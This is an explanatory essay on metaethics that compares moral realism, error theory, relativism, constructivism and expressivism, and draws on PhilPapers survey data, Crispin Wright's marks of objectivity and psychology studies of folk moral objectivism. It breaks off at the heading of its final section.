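# Whether Morality Is Objective like Gravity or Subjective like Art

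## What the question asks and the main answers

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether they can be true, and what would make them true. One of its central questions is whether morality is objective, meaning whether something like tormenting an animal for amusement would be wrong even if everyone who ever lived thought it was fine. People often frame this as a choice between seeing morality as like gravity and seeing it as like taste in art. A dropped stone falls whatever anyone believes, and a person who denies it is mistaken. But when one visitor to a gallery loves a painting that another finds dull, supposedly neither is mistaken.

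Whether morality is objective is a question about morality rather than a question within it. "Is eating meat wrong?" is a moral question, and people argue over it by pointing to what animals suffer or what humans need to eat. "If eating meat is wrong, what makes it wrong, and would it still be wrong if nobody minded?" is a metaethical question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like other works on the subject, calls moral questions first-order and metaethical questions second-order. People who agree on one level may disagree on the other. Of two vegetarians, one may believe that animal suffering gives everyone a reason to stop eating meat, whatever they happen to feel, while the other believes that her vegetarianism expresses a deep attitude and reports no fact. Two doctors who disagree about physician-assisted suicide may both be sure that there is a fact of the matter and that the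 other is wrong about it.

People asked this question long before the term "metaethics" existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* takes Plato's *Republic* as an early case. In it, Thrasymachus argues that justice is whatever serves the stronger, an invention the rich and powerful use to exploit everyone else. Glaucon also thinks that people invented justice, but for a good reason: nobody can reliably impose his own will, everybody dislikes living under someone else's, and common rules keep the peace. Socrates thinks justice is not an invention but an eternal standard by which we can judge any human custom. These views about what justice is don't settle what it requires. A follower of Socrates might conclude that it requires respecting each person, or that it requires promoting happiness, and someone who thinks justice is a convention faces similar choices. Some metaethicists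 go further and hold that their work makes no moral assumptions and has no practical consequences, which is doubtful.

### Why people care which model is right

If morality is objective like gravity, a whole society can be wrong about it. Where almost everyone approved of slavery, their approval was sincere, but on this view it did not make slavery right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as one of the main things at stake in the debate. According to the article, people think the wrongness of slavery is more than a matter of taste or common practice, and they also think they could discover that some of their own disapproval is misguided. But if moral facts do not depend on what we think, all of us could be mistaken about them at once. This makes it hard to claim both that morality is objective and that we are guaranteed to know what it demands.

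Moral progress raises a related worry about the art model. Most people regard the abolition of slavery as an improvement, whereas a shift in fashion from one style of painting to another is only a change. If the sole standard is whatever people approve of at the time, it is hard to see what "improvement" could mean beyond "more like us". Those who favour the art model reply that a society can improve by its own standards, as when people notice that a principle they already accept condemns something they do. Whether that captures everything people mean by moral progress is disputed.

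Many people lean away from the gravity model because they value tolerance, and the model can sound like a licence for preaching to other cultures or conquering them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), most philosophers think it is a mistake to infer that nobody should interfere with another society's morality because morality varies between societies. "We ought to tolerate other societies" is itself a moral claim. If moral claims hold only relative to a society's standards, this one holds only for societies whose standards already favour tolerance, and an expanding empire may have no such standards. The gravity model doesn't imply intolerance either, since a person can believe that moral facts exist and be quite unsure what they are.

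### Some terms

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "Gold is lighter than air" is truth-apt, though false, while "Shut the door" and "Hooray!" are not truth-apt. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, and non-cognitivism denies this. Cognitivists need not think that any moral judgement is true. As Mark van Roojen explains in *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, error theorists and non-cognitivists agree that there are no moral facts but disagree about whether moral statements are meant to state such facts.

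A claim is stance-independent if it is true regardless of what anyone, actual or idealised, believes, feels or chooses about the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would still be made of carbon if we all thought otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Its price is still a fact, which a jeweller can know and a careless buyer can get wrong, so giving up stance-independence does not by itself mean giving up truth or knowledge.

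The definition includes the words "about the matter" because wrongness can depend on minds in other ways. Cruelty requires a perpetrator with intentions and a victim who can suffer, so on any theory its wrongness has something to do with minds. A moral realist denies that its wrongness depends on anyone's judgment of cruelty. People mean several things by "objective", but realists and their opponents mainly disagree about stance-independence.

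### Six answers

Hardly anyone in ordinary life rejects the sentence "cruelty for fun is wrong", which makes it a good test. The philosophers who hold the following views mostly oppose cruelty as firmly as anyone else, but they disagree about what they are doing when they condemn it.

Naturalist realists hold that the sentence "cruelty for fun is wrong" is true, that it would be true whatever anyone thought of cruelty, and that the sciences can study the fact that makes it true. On the utilitarian version, we ought to do whatever produces happiness, and cruelty for fun is wrong because it causes misery, which the sciences can study. Naturalists need not claim that this is obvious from the meaning of "wrong". Many of them expect the nature of wrongness to be discovered, much as people discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned from the meaning of "water". A persistent difficulty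 for naturalists is that calling an act wrong seems to add something to any description of its effects.

Non-naturalist realists respond to that difficulty by denying that wrongness is the kind of property natural science studies, though they agree that the sentence is true and stance-independent. On their view, a list of every physical, psychological and social fact about a cruel act would leave out the further fact that it is wrong. The English philosopher G. E. Moore revived the view at the start of the twentieth century. Its defenders need to explain how this further fact is related to the ordinary ones and how anyone finds out about it. Many answer the second question by pointing to mathematics, which people do not learn by experiment either.

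Error theorists agree with realists that a sentence like "Cruelty for fun is wrong" is an attempt to state a fact, but they conclude that it is not true, because nothing in the world has the property of being wrong. The standard comparison is with atheism. An atheist takes "God loves you" to be a genuine assertion but thinks nothing in the world makes it true, and error theorists think the same of moral claims. They are not saying that cruelty is permissible, since "Cruelty for fun is morally permissible" is also a moral claim and, on the usual form of the theory, also untrue. An error theorist can loathe cruelty and work to stop it while denying that her loathing reflects a moral fact.

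Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to a person, a group or a standard. "Cruelty for fun is wrong" is then true relative to the standards of most present-day societies, but it may have been false relative to those of a people who tormented captives as public entertainment. The relevant standards may be those of the person making the judgement or, in a less common version, those of the people being judged. Relativism is the opposite of absolutism, the view that moral claims are true or false without being relative to anything, and is compatible with objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism imagines someone who believes that different duties bind different castes and that this is just how the universe is. That person is both a relativist and a realist. Most actual relativists, however, tie the standards to what people accept or practise,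 and so do give up stance-independence.

Constructivists think "cruelty is wrong" is true because it follows from a certain standpoint or procedure of practical reasoning. Some look to what fully rational agents would require of one another, others to what an impartial spectator would approve. Nobody reasoning from such a standpoint could accept a rule that lets people torment others for amusement. Constructivists say the wrongness of cruelty consists in this, rather than in a prior fact that the reasoners detect. Real people reason badly and favor their own interests, so on this view an entire society can be mistaken about morality. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a kind of realism. Many realists object that any account on which moral truth depends on us has changed the subject, but other self-described realists accept at least some versions of constructivism.

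Expressivists hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes or plans they express, not from facts they describe. A. J. Ayer gave an early, blunt version of this view in 1936, when he wrote that saying stealing money is wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. On his account, "Cruelty for fun is wrong" vents condemnation of cruelty but does not report it. "I disapprove of cruelty" does report an attitude, and it is false if the speaker secretly enjoys cruelty, whereas a gasp of horror is neither true nor false. (The view that moral claims report the speaker's attitudes is one meaning of "subjectivism".) Ayer's version struggles with the fact that "wrong" behaves grammatically like any other predicate, since one can ask whether stealing is wrong or reason from the premise that it is. Present-day expressivists have worked on that problem. According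 to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), most of them are quasi-realists, who try to vindicate everyday moral practice while keeping the idea that moral sentences express attitudes.

These views do not divide neatly into those that treat morality like gravity and those that treat it like art. Naturalist realism is closest to the gravity model, and simple forms of relativism and expressivism are closest to the art model. Constructivists think that there are moral truths and that people can be wrong about them, but deny that these truths are independent of everyone's stance. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to describe objective facts, as claims in physics are, but that there are no such moral facts.

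### What philosophers believe

The best evidence of how philosophers divide over these positions comes from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions, following a smaller survey in 2009. The 2020 survey still appears to be the latest general survey of the profession. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives two percentages for each answer, one for everyone who endorsed it and one for those who endorsed only that answer. Both percentages exclude people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

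| Question (number answering) | Answer | Endorsed it | Endorsed only it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaethics (1,719) | Moral realism | 62% | 62% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 26% | 26% |
| Moral judgement (1,636) | Cognitivism | 69% | 68% |
| | Non-cognitivism | 21% | 20% |
| Morality (1,024) | Naturalist realism | 32% | 28% |
| | Non-naturalism | 27% | 24% |
| | Constructivism | 21% | 18% |
| | Expressivism | 11% | 8% |
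| | Error theory | 5% | 4% |
| Aesthetic value (1,700) | Objective | 44% | 40% |
| | Subjective | 41% | 37% |

Realism has a clear majority, but philosophers define it in different ways. The philosopher Crispin Wright complained in 1992 that someone who professes realism about ethics has, for most philosophical audiences, "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". On some definitions, a realist need only hold that some moral claims are true, which a constructivist can also accept. That may be why 62 per cent chose realism on the two-way question but only 52 per cent chose exactly one of the two realist options on the five-way question. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the five-way question. Relativism was not among the five options, so its supporters had to pick a similar view or write in their own.

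Only 23 per cent of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey. The five-way question went to a random sixth of respondents, but many others also chose to answer it, which could have skewed the results. Among the random sixth alone, however, no option's share differed by more than about a point and a half. Among respondents who picked one or more of the five options, 39 per cent of specialists in metaethics favoured non-naturalism, against 29 per cent of other respondents, and 16 per cent favoured expressivism, against 11 per cent. A poll of experts is weak evidence about which view is true, especially in philosophy, where nobody has shown that opinion tends to converge on the truth. The survey does show that realism is a mainstream position and that no single account of what moral facts are has majority support.

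Philosophers split almost evenly over whether aesthetic value is subjective, which people take for granted when they call morality "subjective, like art". In a group of leading departments that can be compared over time, the objective view of aesthetic value led by 41 per cent to 35 in 2009, and by 2020 the two views were level at 38. Among philosophers who took a side, 75 per cent of specialists in aesthetics favoured the objective view, against 53 per cent of the others. Respondents who accepted moral realism also tended to think aesthetic value objective, with a correlation of 0.49.

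## What "objective" and "subjective" can mean

Two people who disagree about whether beauty is objective may mean different things by "objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* collects more than a dozen ways J. L. Mackie used the word in a single chapter of his 1977 book *Ethics*, the best-known defence of error theory. An objective value would be, among other things, something we could know or perceive, something prior to our preferences, a source of authority outside our choices, part of the fabric of the world, something outside the mind, and something that figures in explanations. Mackie did not think an objective thing had to fit every description. Subatomic particles help to explain what happens, and that can be enough to make them objective even though nobody perceives them. Another of the descriptions is that we can introspect the thing, which a headache fits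 even though it is not outside the mind.

Six questions distinguish most of the meanings people give to "objective" and "subjective." Does the thing need minds to exist? Does anyone's opinion settle the matter? Could everyone be wrong about it? Is the answer the same for every judge? Does the fact help explain what we observe? Would competent inquirers eventually agree?

Some answers constrain others. If a community's opinion settles a matter, the whole community cannot be wrong about it. If the right answer changes from judge to judge, we should not expect judges to converge. But independence from minds does not guarantee agreement, because a thing can exist without minds and still be impossible for anyone to learn about, as some event long ago in a distant galaxy might be. People can also agree about things that depend on minds. Chess players agree almost perfectly about which moves are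 legal, though chess would not exist without them.

In the answers below, "contested" means that philosophers defend more than one view.

| | Does it need minds to exist? | Does opinion settle it? | Could everyone be wrong? | Same answer for every judge? | Does it help explain what we observe? | Would competent inquirers converge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | No | No | Yes | Yes, given a frame of reference | Yes | Yes |
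| A theorem | Contested | No | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| A pain | Yes | Contested | Contested | Yes | Yes | Contested |
| The colour of a mailbox | Contested | Contested | Yes, in poor light | Contested | Contested | Yes, if they have normal eyesight |
| The price of a diamond | Yes | Yes, that of buyers and sellers together | Contested | Yes, for a given market and day | Only through people's attitudes | Yes |
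| The taste of spinach (nice or nasty) | Yes | Yes, that of each eater | No | No | Only through people's attitudes | No |
| The beauty of a painting | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |

Theorems are hard to classify as objective or subjective because philosophers disagree about what mathematics describes. Platonists hold that numbers are abstract objects that have no location or effects and would exist even if nobody ever counted. Intuitionists hold that mathematicians construct what they study. The philosopher Michael Dummett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that platonists compare the mathematician to an astronomer or explorer, while intuitionists compare her to a sculptor or imaginative writer. Under either view, she cannot prove whatever she would like to be true, so opinion does not settle mathematical questions even if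 minds create what mathematics describes.

A pain exists only when somebody feels it, so the American philosopher John Searle calls pain subjective in its way of existing. Claims about pain can still be objective, in the sense that anyone can get them right or wrong. If Ana had a headache at noon, a doctor who says she didn't is mistaken, and so is a biographer who says the same a century later. Whether Ana herself could be mistaken is disputed. On one view, nobody can be in pain without at least believing that they are, which would give her own opinion a special role.

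People usually offer art as the example of something subjective, yet every answer about beauty is contested. G. E. Moore even held that beauty does not need an audience. *The Many Moral Realisms* (Sayre-McCord, 1986) discusses a passage in which he argued that it is better for a beautiful world to exist than an ugly one, even if no human could ever see either. Few philosophers go that far, but the profession is evenly split over aesthetic value. A row for wrongness would also be marked "contested" throughout, and the arguments over those entries make up much of metaethics.

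Gravity is objective and the taste of spinach is subjective in almost every sense of those words, but many ordinary things fall in between. Asking whether morality is like one or the other therefore leaves out other possibilities. Pain, like taste, needs a mind, but it makes a dog limp whether or not anyone believes the dog is hurt. Prices depend on opinion, as taste does, but a tourist who thinks a $1,000 stone costs $10 is wrong.

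### What is objective about gravity

Even a question about gravity can depend on what a word means. An astronaut on the International Space Station, about 250 miles (400 km) up, floats, and a scale under her feet would read zero. The Earth's gravitational field is still 88.8 per cent as strong there as it is on the ground, according to NASA's *What is Microgravity?*, although many people think there is no gravity in space. Nothing presses on the scale because the astronaut, the scale and the station are all falling at the same rate. They travel at 17,500 miles per hour, so they fall around the Earth instead of into it. Someone who uses "weight" to mean the reading on the scale will say the astronaut has none, and someone who means the pull in Newton's theory will say she has some. Their disagreement ends once each explains which quantity they mean.

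In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, even the strength of gravity's pull depends on the reference frame, the system of positions and times that physicists choose for describing motion. In a small enough region, the pull vanishes in a frame that falls freely and returns in a frame fixed to the ground. But the curvature of spacetime, which the theory identifies with gravity, doesn't depend on the frame. If two balls are released side by side in a lift falling straight down towards an Earth without air, they drift slowly together, because each is heading for the Earth's centre. No change of frame removes this effect, because if the balls eventually touch in one frame, they touch in every frame.

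The objective part of gravity is the curvature of spacetime, together with the rules that let any observer work out what another will measure. The pull varies between reference frames, but it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Even a camera has a reference frame, though it has no beliefs, and a passenger in a falling lift floats even if she believes she is standing on solid ground.

### Relative but not up to us

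A claim can be true only relative to something and still not depend on what anyone thinks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines someone who believes that moral duties depend on caste. If warriors must fight and priests must not, "You ought to fight" is true when said to a warrior and false when said to a priest. Yet a whole society could be wrong about which duties go with which caste, just as it could be wrong about the height of a mountain.

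A theory can also be absolutist but stance-dependent. On an ideal observer theory, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. This makes the theory stance-dependent, because rightness consists in a response, even if only a hypothetical one. But if there is one such observer for all cases, the answer is the same for everyone, in every society, so the theory is absolutist and it would be a mistake to reject it for making morality relative.

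Joyce suspects that people treat relativism and realism as opposites because they confuse being relative with depending on what people think. Most relativists believe that morality is both relative and dependent on what people think, but an argument against one claim does not necessarily count against the other. For example, if two cultures have different duties because their circumstances differ, it does not follow that either culture invented its duties.

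### Depending on minds

A fact can depend on minds in several ways, so defining objective facts as those that do not depend on minds is ambiguous. Cars exist because people designed them, but a parked car stays where it is if everyone forgets about it. The price of Joyce's diamond depends on us more closely, since it would change if everyone came to value the stone differently, while the carbon in it would not. One person's opinion is not enough to change the price, so a jeweller cannot make her stock worth a million dollars by privately deciding that it is.

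Whether everyone could be wrong about a price depends on how price is defined. Suppose a diamond is in a box of costume jewellery, and everyone who sees it takes it for glass. If its price is what people would pay for it today, it is worth a few dollars and nobody is mistaken. But if its price is what they would pay if they knew it was a diamond, it is worth $1,000 and everyone is wrong about it. The second definition still ties price to attitudes, but to better-informed ones than people actually have. Ideal observer theories tie morality to attitudes in the same way.

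Sayre-McCord argues that independence from minds is a bad test of realism. A realist about psychology thinks that people really do have pains and beliefs, even though pains and beliefs depend on minds. Applied to ethics, the test would refute moral realism too easily, because the wrongness of many acts, such as cruelty, depends on harm or intention, and so on minds, whether or not moral realism is true.

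He proposes dropping the requirement, so that a realist about a subject need only hold that some of its claims, taken literally, are true. He then sorts claims by what role, if any, people play in making them true. Claims about pain are subjectivist, because they are about the states of an individual. Claims about which chess moves are legal are intersubjectivist, because they are about the practices of a group. Claims about electrons are objectivist, because we can say what makes them true without referring to people. He allows realism about all three kinds.

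This avoids the trivial victory, but it also counts as a moral realist someone who thinks that "stealing is wrong" means only "our society has a convention against stealing", since there are such conventions. Most people who worry about whether morality is objective would not find that reassuring. Joyce describes a compromise in terminology, in which minimal realism is the view that some moral claims are true and robust realism adds that the facts are objective. The traditional dispute is about robust realism, so it still needs an account of independence that harm does not violate.

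One such account separates a moral principle from the facts to which it applies. Take a utilitarian who thinks that we ought to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Whether an act is wrong then depends on what people want. But the principle that their wants matter in this way may not depend on anyone believing it or wanting it to be true. Sayre-McCord grants that a utilitarian can hold both views at once, and suggests that John Stuart Mill did. In the Routledge Encyclopedia's *Moral Realism*, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy (2011) compares moral agreement to agreement about a bomb: agreeing that an action is right no more makes it right than agreeing that a bomb is safe makes it safe. The bomb's danger depends on people, since it consists largely in what the bomb would do to them, but it does not depend on what they think of the bomb.

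Cuneo gives a more technical definition in *Moral Stance-Independence*. A fact is stance-independent if a full account of what it consists in can be given without mentioning anyone's attitudes, actual or hypothetical. The definition is harder to apply to the morality of a particular act, because a full account may have to mention the preferences of the people affected, as it does for the utilitarian. It works better for basic moral principles, and realists and constructivists mostly disagree at that level.

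### Crispin Wright's marks of realism

If "objective" covers several properties, perhaps philosophers should stop looking for the one that matters. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright proposed that realism has several separable marks, so a subject can be more or less realist depending on how many of them it has.

Wright does not treat truth as a mark of objectivity. *Science Denial, Cognitive Command and the Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (Wright, 2024) points out that we call remarks about what is funny or tasty "true" but hesitate to rank them with science for objectivity. For Wright, sentences can be true or false if they have the grammar of assertions (we can negate them, put them after "if", and say that someone believes them) and there are accepted standards for using them. Moral sentences meet both conditions. What truth consists in may still differ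 from subject to subject, as identity does. *Truth in Ethics* (Wright, 1995) notes that what makes something the same table over time is arguably its continuous path through space, which cannot be what makes two numbers the same. Wright suggests that in comedy, and perhaps in ethics, a claim is true if it is "superassertible", meaning that some body of evidence justifies it and no further information would ever undo that justification. This allows an anti-realist to say sincerely that cruelty is wrong.

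In *Truth Wronged*, his review of the book, Rumfitt (1995) objects that Wright's conditions for truth are too easy to meet. There are firm standards for saying "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" or "We declare war", but someone who says these things is performing an act, not asserting anything. On a plausible view, a sentence is an assertion only if it expresses a belief, and cognitivists and non-cognitivists disagree about whether moral sentences do. If Rumfitt is right, grammar cannot settle that disagreement. Wright's marks may still be useful to people who already agree that moral claims can be true.

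One possible mark of objectivity is that a claim could be true even if nobody could ever find out, as a claim about a remote galaxy might be. By contrast, it makes little sense to say that a joke is hilarious but that humans are incapable, even in principle, of noticing. Wright thinks most people would place morality nearer to the joke, with exceptions such as those who identify right action with God's will or with the best long-run consequences, either of which might escape us. But he does not think a moral realist has to believe in undiscoverable duties, so failing this test would not settle much about whether morality is objective.

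Another mark of objectivity concerns whether best judgement detects the facts or fixes them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (1998) describes a best judgement of colour roughly as one made by a person with normal sight, outdoors, in the shade, on a lightly overcast summer afternoon. If colour is a secondary quality, such judgements determine which things are red, whereas best judgements of shape only detect which things are square. Wright sets four requirements for saying that judgement fixes the facts. We must be able to know without investigation that best judgement and truth coincide. We must be able to specify the good conditions without the empty phrase "whatever it takes to get it right". Whether those conditions hold must not depend on the facts in question. And there must be no better explanation of why best judgement and truth coincide. He argues that colour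 meets these requirements and that morality does not. One difficulty for morality is that a good judge of cruelty presumably has to be humane, and whether someone is humane is already a moral question.

Wright gives the most weight in ethics to cognitive command and width of cosmological role. A subject has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any difference of opinion about it must involve a cognitive shortcoming on somebody's part, such as ignorance, inattention or prejudice. Wright excludes disputes that arise only because a word is vague. The idea comes from thinking of belief as a kind of recording. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, something went wrong with a camera or with the way someone used it. Similarly, if two people disagree about the mass of a rock, at least one of them has made a mistake, but they can disagree about whether spinach tastes good when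 nothing is wrong with either's sense of taste. Many moral disputes involve a cognitive shortcoming, but a realist has to show that they all must. Wright doubts this for disputes over suicide, sexual morality or the status of animals.

One objection from Timothy Williamson, another British philosopher, was that cognitive command is trivial. In *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, Wright (1994) replied to him. The objection can be put this way. Suppose that truth in comedy is superassertibility. If two people who understand the word "funny" disagree about a joke, they disagree about what the evidence supports. So at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, or missed that it supports neither side. Misjudging evidence is a cognitive shortcoming, so comedy has cognitive command, and so does everything else people argue about. To keep the test useful, a defender has to look for a shortcoming we could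 identify without first deciding who is right about the joke, such as missing the punchline.

Width of cosmological role is how much a kind of fact explains apart from people's beliefs about it. Wright's example is a frozen pond. The ice explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen. It also explains why the goldfish gather near the bottom, why a walker slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero Celsius, whether or not anyone has noticed the ice. Wright finds it hard to think of anything similar that an obligation explains. If a debtor repays a loan because she ought to, the obligation seems to explain the repayment through her recognising it. He thinks we can know about this limit without doing any research, unlike the limits of a physical property that merely happens to have few effects.

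Wright tentatively concludes that anti-realism about morality is more likely to be right. His arguments are not aimed at realists who identify moral facts with God's will or with natural facts such as effects on welfare, which could plainly explain many things. He also denies that his kind of anti-realism requires tolerance of every moral opinion. An anti-realist may have to concede that her opponent has made no cognitive mistake, but she can still think the opponent callous. The American philosopher Gideon Rosen doubts that any of these marks captures a sense of "objective" deep enough to be what realists and anti-realists have long disagreed about. But a moral realist who accepts the marks could reply to Wright by finding a hidden mistake in every moral dispute, or something that a moral fact explains even when nobody has noticed that fact.

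## How ordinary moral thought treats right and wrong

The philosopher David Enoch starts with how people already think when they argue, regret and make decisions, whereas applying Crispin Wright's marks of realism to morality requires arguing about what moral truth is like. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, he suspects that most people who consider themselves moral relativists are not. He calls a subject objective if its facts exist independently of what we think or feel about them, which is close to stance-independence. He offers three tests that readers can try on themselves.

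### Enoch's three tests

We seem to think that slavery would still be wrong even if we approved of it. Enoch supports this by comparing three remarks. The first is a joke he borrows from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which a child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The child forgets that if he liked spinach, he would have no reason to avoid it. In the second, a woman says she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, which is false. This isn't funny, since the Earth's position doesn't depend on her beliefs. In the third, a man says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, which is wrong. Enoch thinks this makes as much sense as the remark about the Earth.

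Enoch's second test is what disagreement feels like. Arguing over whether bitter chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like stating a preference and perhaps trying to win the other person over. Arguing over whether human activity contributes to global warming feels like trying to find a truth that existed before the argument began. Enoch asks readers to imagine a serious moral argument, such as one about abortion, and notice which of these it resembles. To him it feels exactly like the argument about warming. The same contrast appears when someone deliberates alone. A person choosing a chocolate bar asks herself what she likes, while a person wondering whether to pay more for a hybrid car asks how cars affect the climate. Enoch thinks someone wondering whether an abortion would be wrong is in a similar position to the car buyer.

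The third test is to ask what would be true if people thought otherwise. Top hats are out of fashion, but they wouldn't be if we all wore them and thought they were cool. Smoking causes cancer and would still do so if everyone thought it was harmless. Enoch believes that discrimination against women would still be wrong in a society that fully approved of it, which is why a member of that society would have good reason to fight for reform.

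For Enoch, the three tests establish that moral talk aspires to objectivity. Whether anything in the world satisfies that aspiration is a separate question. Many religious people would get the same results for their faith. A Catholic may be glad that she was brought up Catholic, feel that atheists are mistaken, and think that her Church's doctrines would be true even if she stopped believing them. Her reactions show what the world would have to be like for her beliefs to be true, but not that God exists. Similarly, an error theorist can accept all three results about morality and still hold that nothing satisfies the aspiration.

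The tests may not show even that moral thought aspires to objectivity. Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel have long asked children and adults whether hitting someone would still be wrong in a place where everybody thought it was fine, a question much like Enoch's third. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, point out that a person can answer "yes" without being an objectivist. Their example is someone who thinks it wrong for any radio station anywhere to play Britney Spears, but admits that this rests only on her own distaste. She applies her standard to everyone, but she doesn't think anything beyond her attitude makes it correct. Someone could judge an imagined sexist society in the same way, which is roughly how expressivists try to pass Enoch's tests.

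Enoch also relies on his own reactions and guesses that his readers will share them. Other researchers have asked people with no training in philosophy similar questions.

### Responses to disagreement

In the influential study *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements. Some were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), some ethical (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad), some about convention (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) and some about taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students rated how much they agreed with each statement and classed it as true, false or an opinion.

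The experimenter then chose five statements about which a student had strong views, two of them ethical and one of each other kind, and told her that an earlier participant had disagreed with her about each one. She could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither was mistaken, that she might be the mistaken one, or "other". A statement scored 3 if the student had called it true or false and thought somebody was mistaken, 2 if she had done only one of these, and 1 if she had done neither.

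Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. In a second experiment, with 76 participants, Goodwin and Darley instead opened by asking whether there could be a correct answer about whether the statement was true. Ethical statements then scored 2.60, not significantly different from the 2.70 for factual ones. Enoch would predict roughly these averages. They do not simply reflect how strongly people agreed, because most students in the first experiment preferred Sinatra and 97 per cent of them still classed his superiority as an opinion.

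However, the averages come from moral statements that students felt strongly about. Their answers to the opening question, which covered the whole list, varied far more.

| Statement | Called it true (first experiment) | Said it can have a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, average | 84% | 89% |
| Conventions, average | 55% | 64% |
| Driving through a red light is wrong | 80% | 86% |
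| Ethical statements, average | 37% | 53% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 61% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 2% | 22% |
| Matters of taste, average | 7% | 17% |

Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment put all eight ethical statements in the same category. Students generally agreed that abortion and assisted death were permissible, but almost none called these claims true. This may be partly because "that's an opinion" often means only that people dispute a claim in everyday English. The second experiment's wording avoided this problem, and the gap between robbery and abortion remained. Psychologists use the term metaethical pluralism for this pattern, in which the same person treats some moral questions as having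 a right answer and others as not having one.

Scores also varied with religious belief. Across the two experiments, the 84 participants who did not base their ethics on a divine being averaged 2.43 for ethical statements. The 12 who did, and who denied or doubted that anything could be right or wrong without God, averaged 2.95.

### What the questions measure

Goodwin and Darley counted a student as more objectivist if she said that someone who disagreed with her was surely mistaken, but a cultural relativist could say the same. If she thinks an act is wrong whenever most people in her culture think it is, she will also think that two Americans who disagree about robbery cannot both be right. Calling a moral statement true doesn't indicate objectivism either, because subjectivists think moral statements can be true if they match somebody's attitudes. Hopster (2019), in *The meta-ethical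 significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, adds that constructivists also accept that moral statements are true or false, although many philosophers reserve "objectivism" for the view that moral truth is stance-independent.

Survey questions about whether a rule applies to everyone can misclassify people in a similar way. Joyce's believer in caste duties would look like a relativist despite being a realist, and the enemy of Britney Spears would look like an objectivist despite not being a realist.

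Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, review several dozen studies and list further problems. A student who calls the statement "stem cell research is permissible" false may only be expressing opposition to the research. Philosophers in this debate usually use "true" to mean "corresponds to the facts", but participants may not. Some participants may have no view about moral objectivity and give whatever answer seems reasonable at the time.

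Lance Bush and David Moss have argued that many people do not understand the survey questions as intended. *Signaling (in)tolerance*, a 2025 paper by Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, reports an example. Participants were told about people who held either that moral disagreements have at most one correct answer or that each side can be correct by its own standards. These people explicitly said they meant all moral issues, but 42 per cent of participants thought that at least one of them meant only some.

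### A redesigned survey

The philosopher Thomas Pölzler and the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright (not the Wright who wrote *Truth and Objectivity*) tried to fix these problems in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019). They first taught participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, then tested their understanding. They surveyed 172 students and online workers and excluded 55 for careless or poor answers. The remaining 117 answered questions about morality in general and about particular moral statements, with options for realism and the main kinds of anti-realism.

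On average, 77 per cent of answers to the general questions and 89 per cent of answers about particular statements were anti-realist. One question asked what morality most resembles. Ten per cent of participants chose science or mathematics, 46 per cent chose social conventions, 28 per cent chose personal taste and 11 per cent chose religion. The rest chose superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!". Half the participants gave anti-realist answers almost throughout, and nobody was as consistently realist.

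Pölzler and Wright counted the view that God's will determines right and wrong as realist. Elsewhere they counted it as non-objectivist, because it makes morality depend on a mind. Counting it that way raised the two anti-realist averages to 87 and 92 per cent.

Pölzler and Wright rescored their own data to see how much the older method had exaggerated realism. When they followed earlier researchers and counted as realist anyone who said that only one of two disagreeing people from the same culture could be right, the realist share of answers about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. But many of these people had said that both were right when asked about two people from different cultures, each of whom held the usual view in their own culture.

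The new survey also has weaknesses. Most questions offered four anti-realist options and two realist ones, so random answers would have been about two-thirds anti-realist. Pölzler and Wright reply that they excluded careless participants, and that in separate research people gave mostly realist answers when their question about disagreement was about scientific statements. They concede that the instructions may have influenced participants, and that none of their moral statements concerned anything as extreme as murder or rape.

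### Judges from distant cultures

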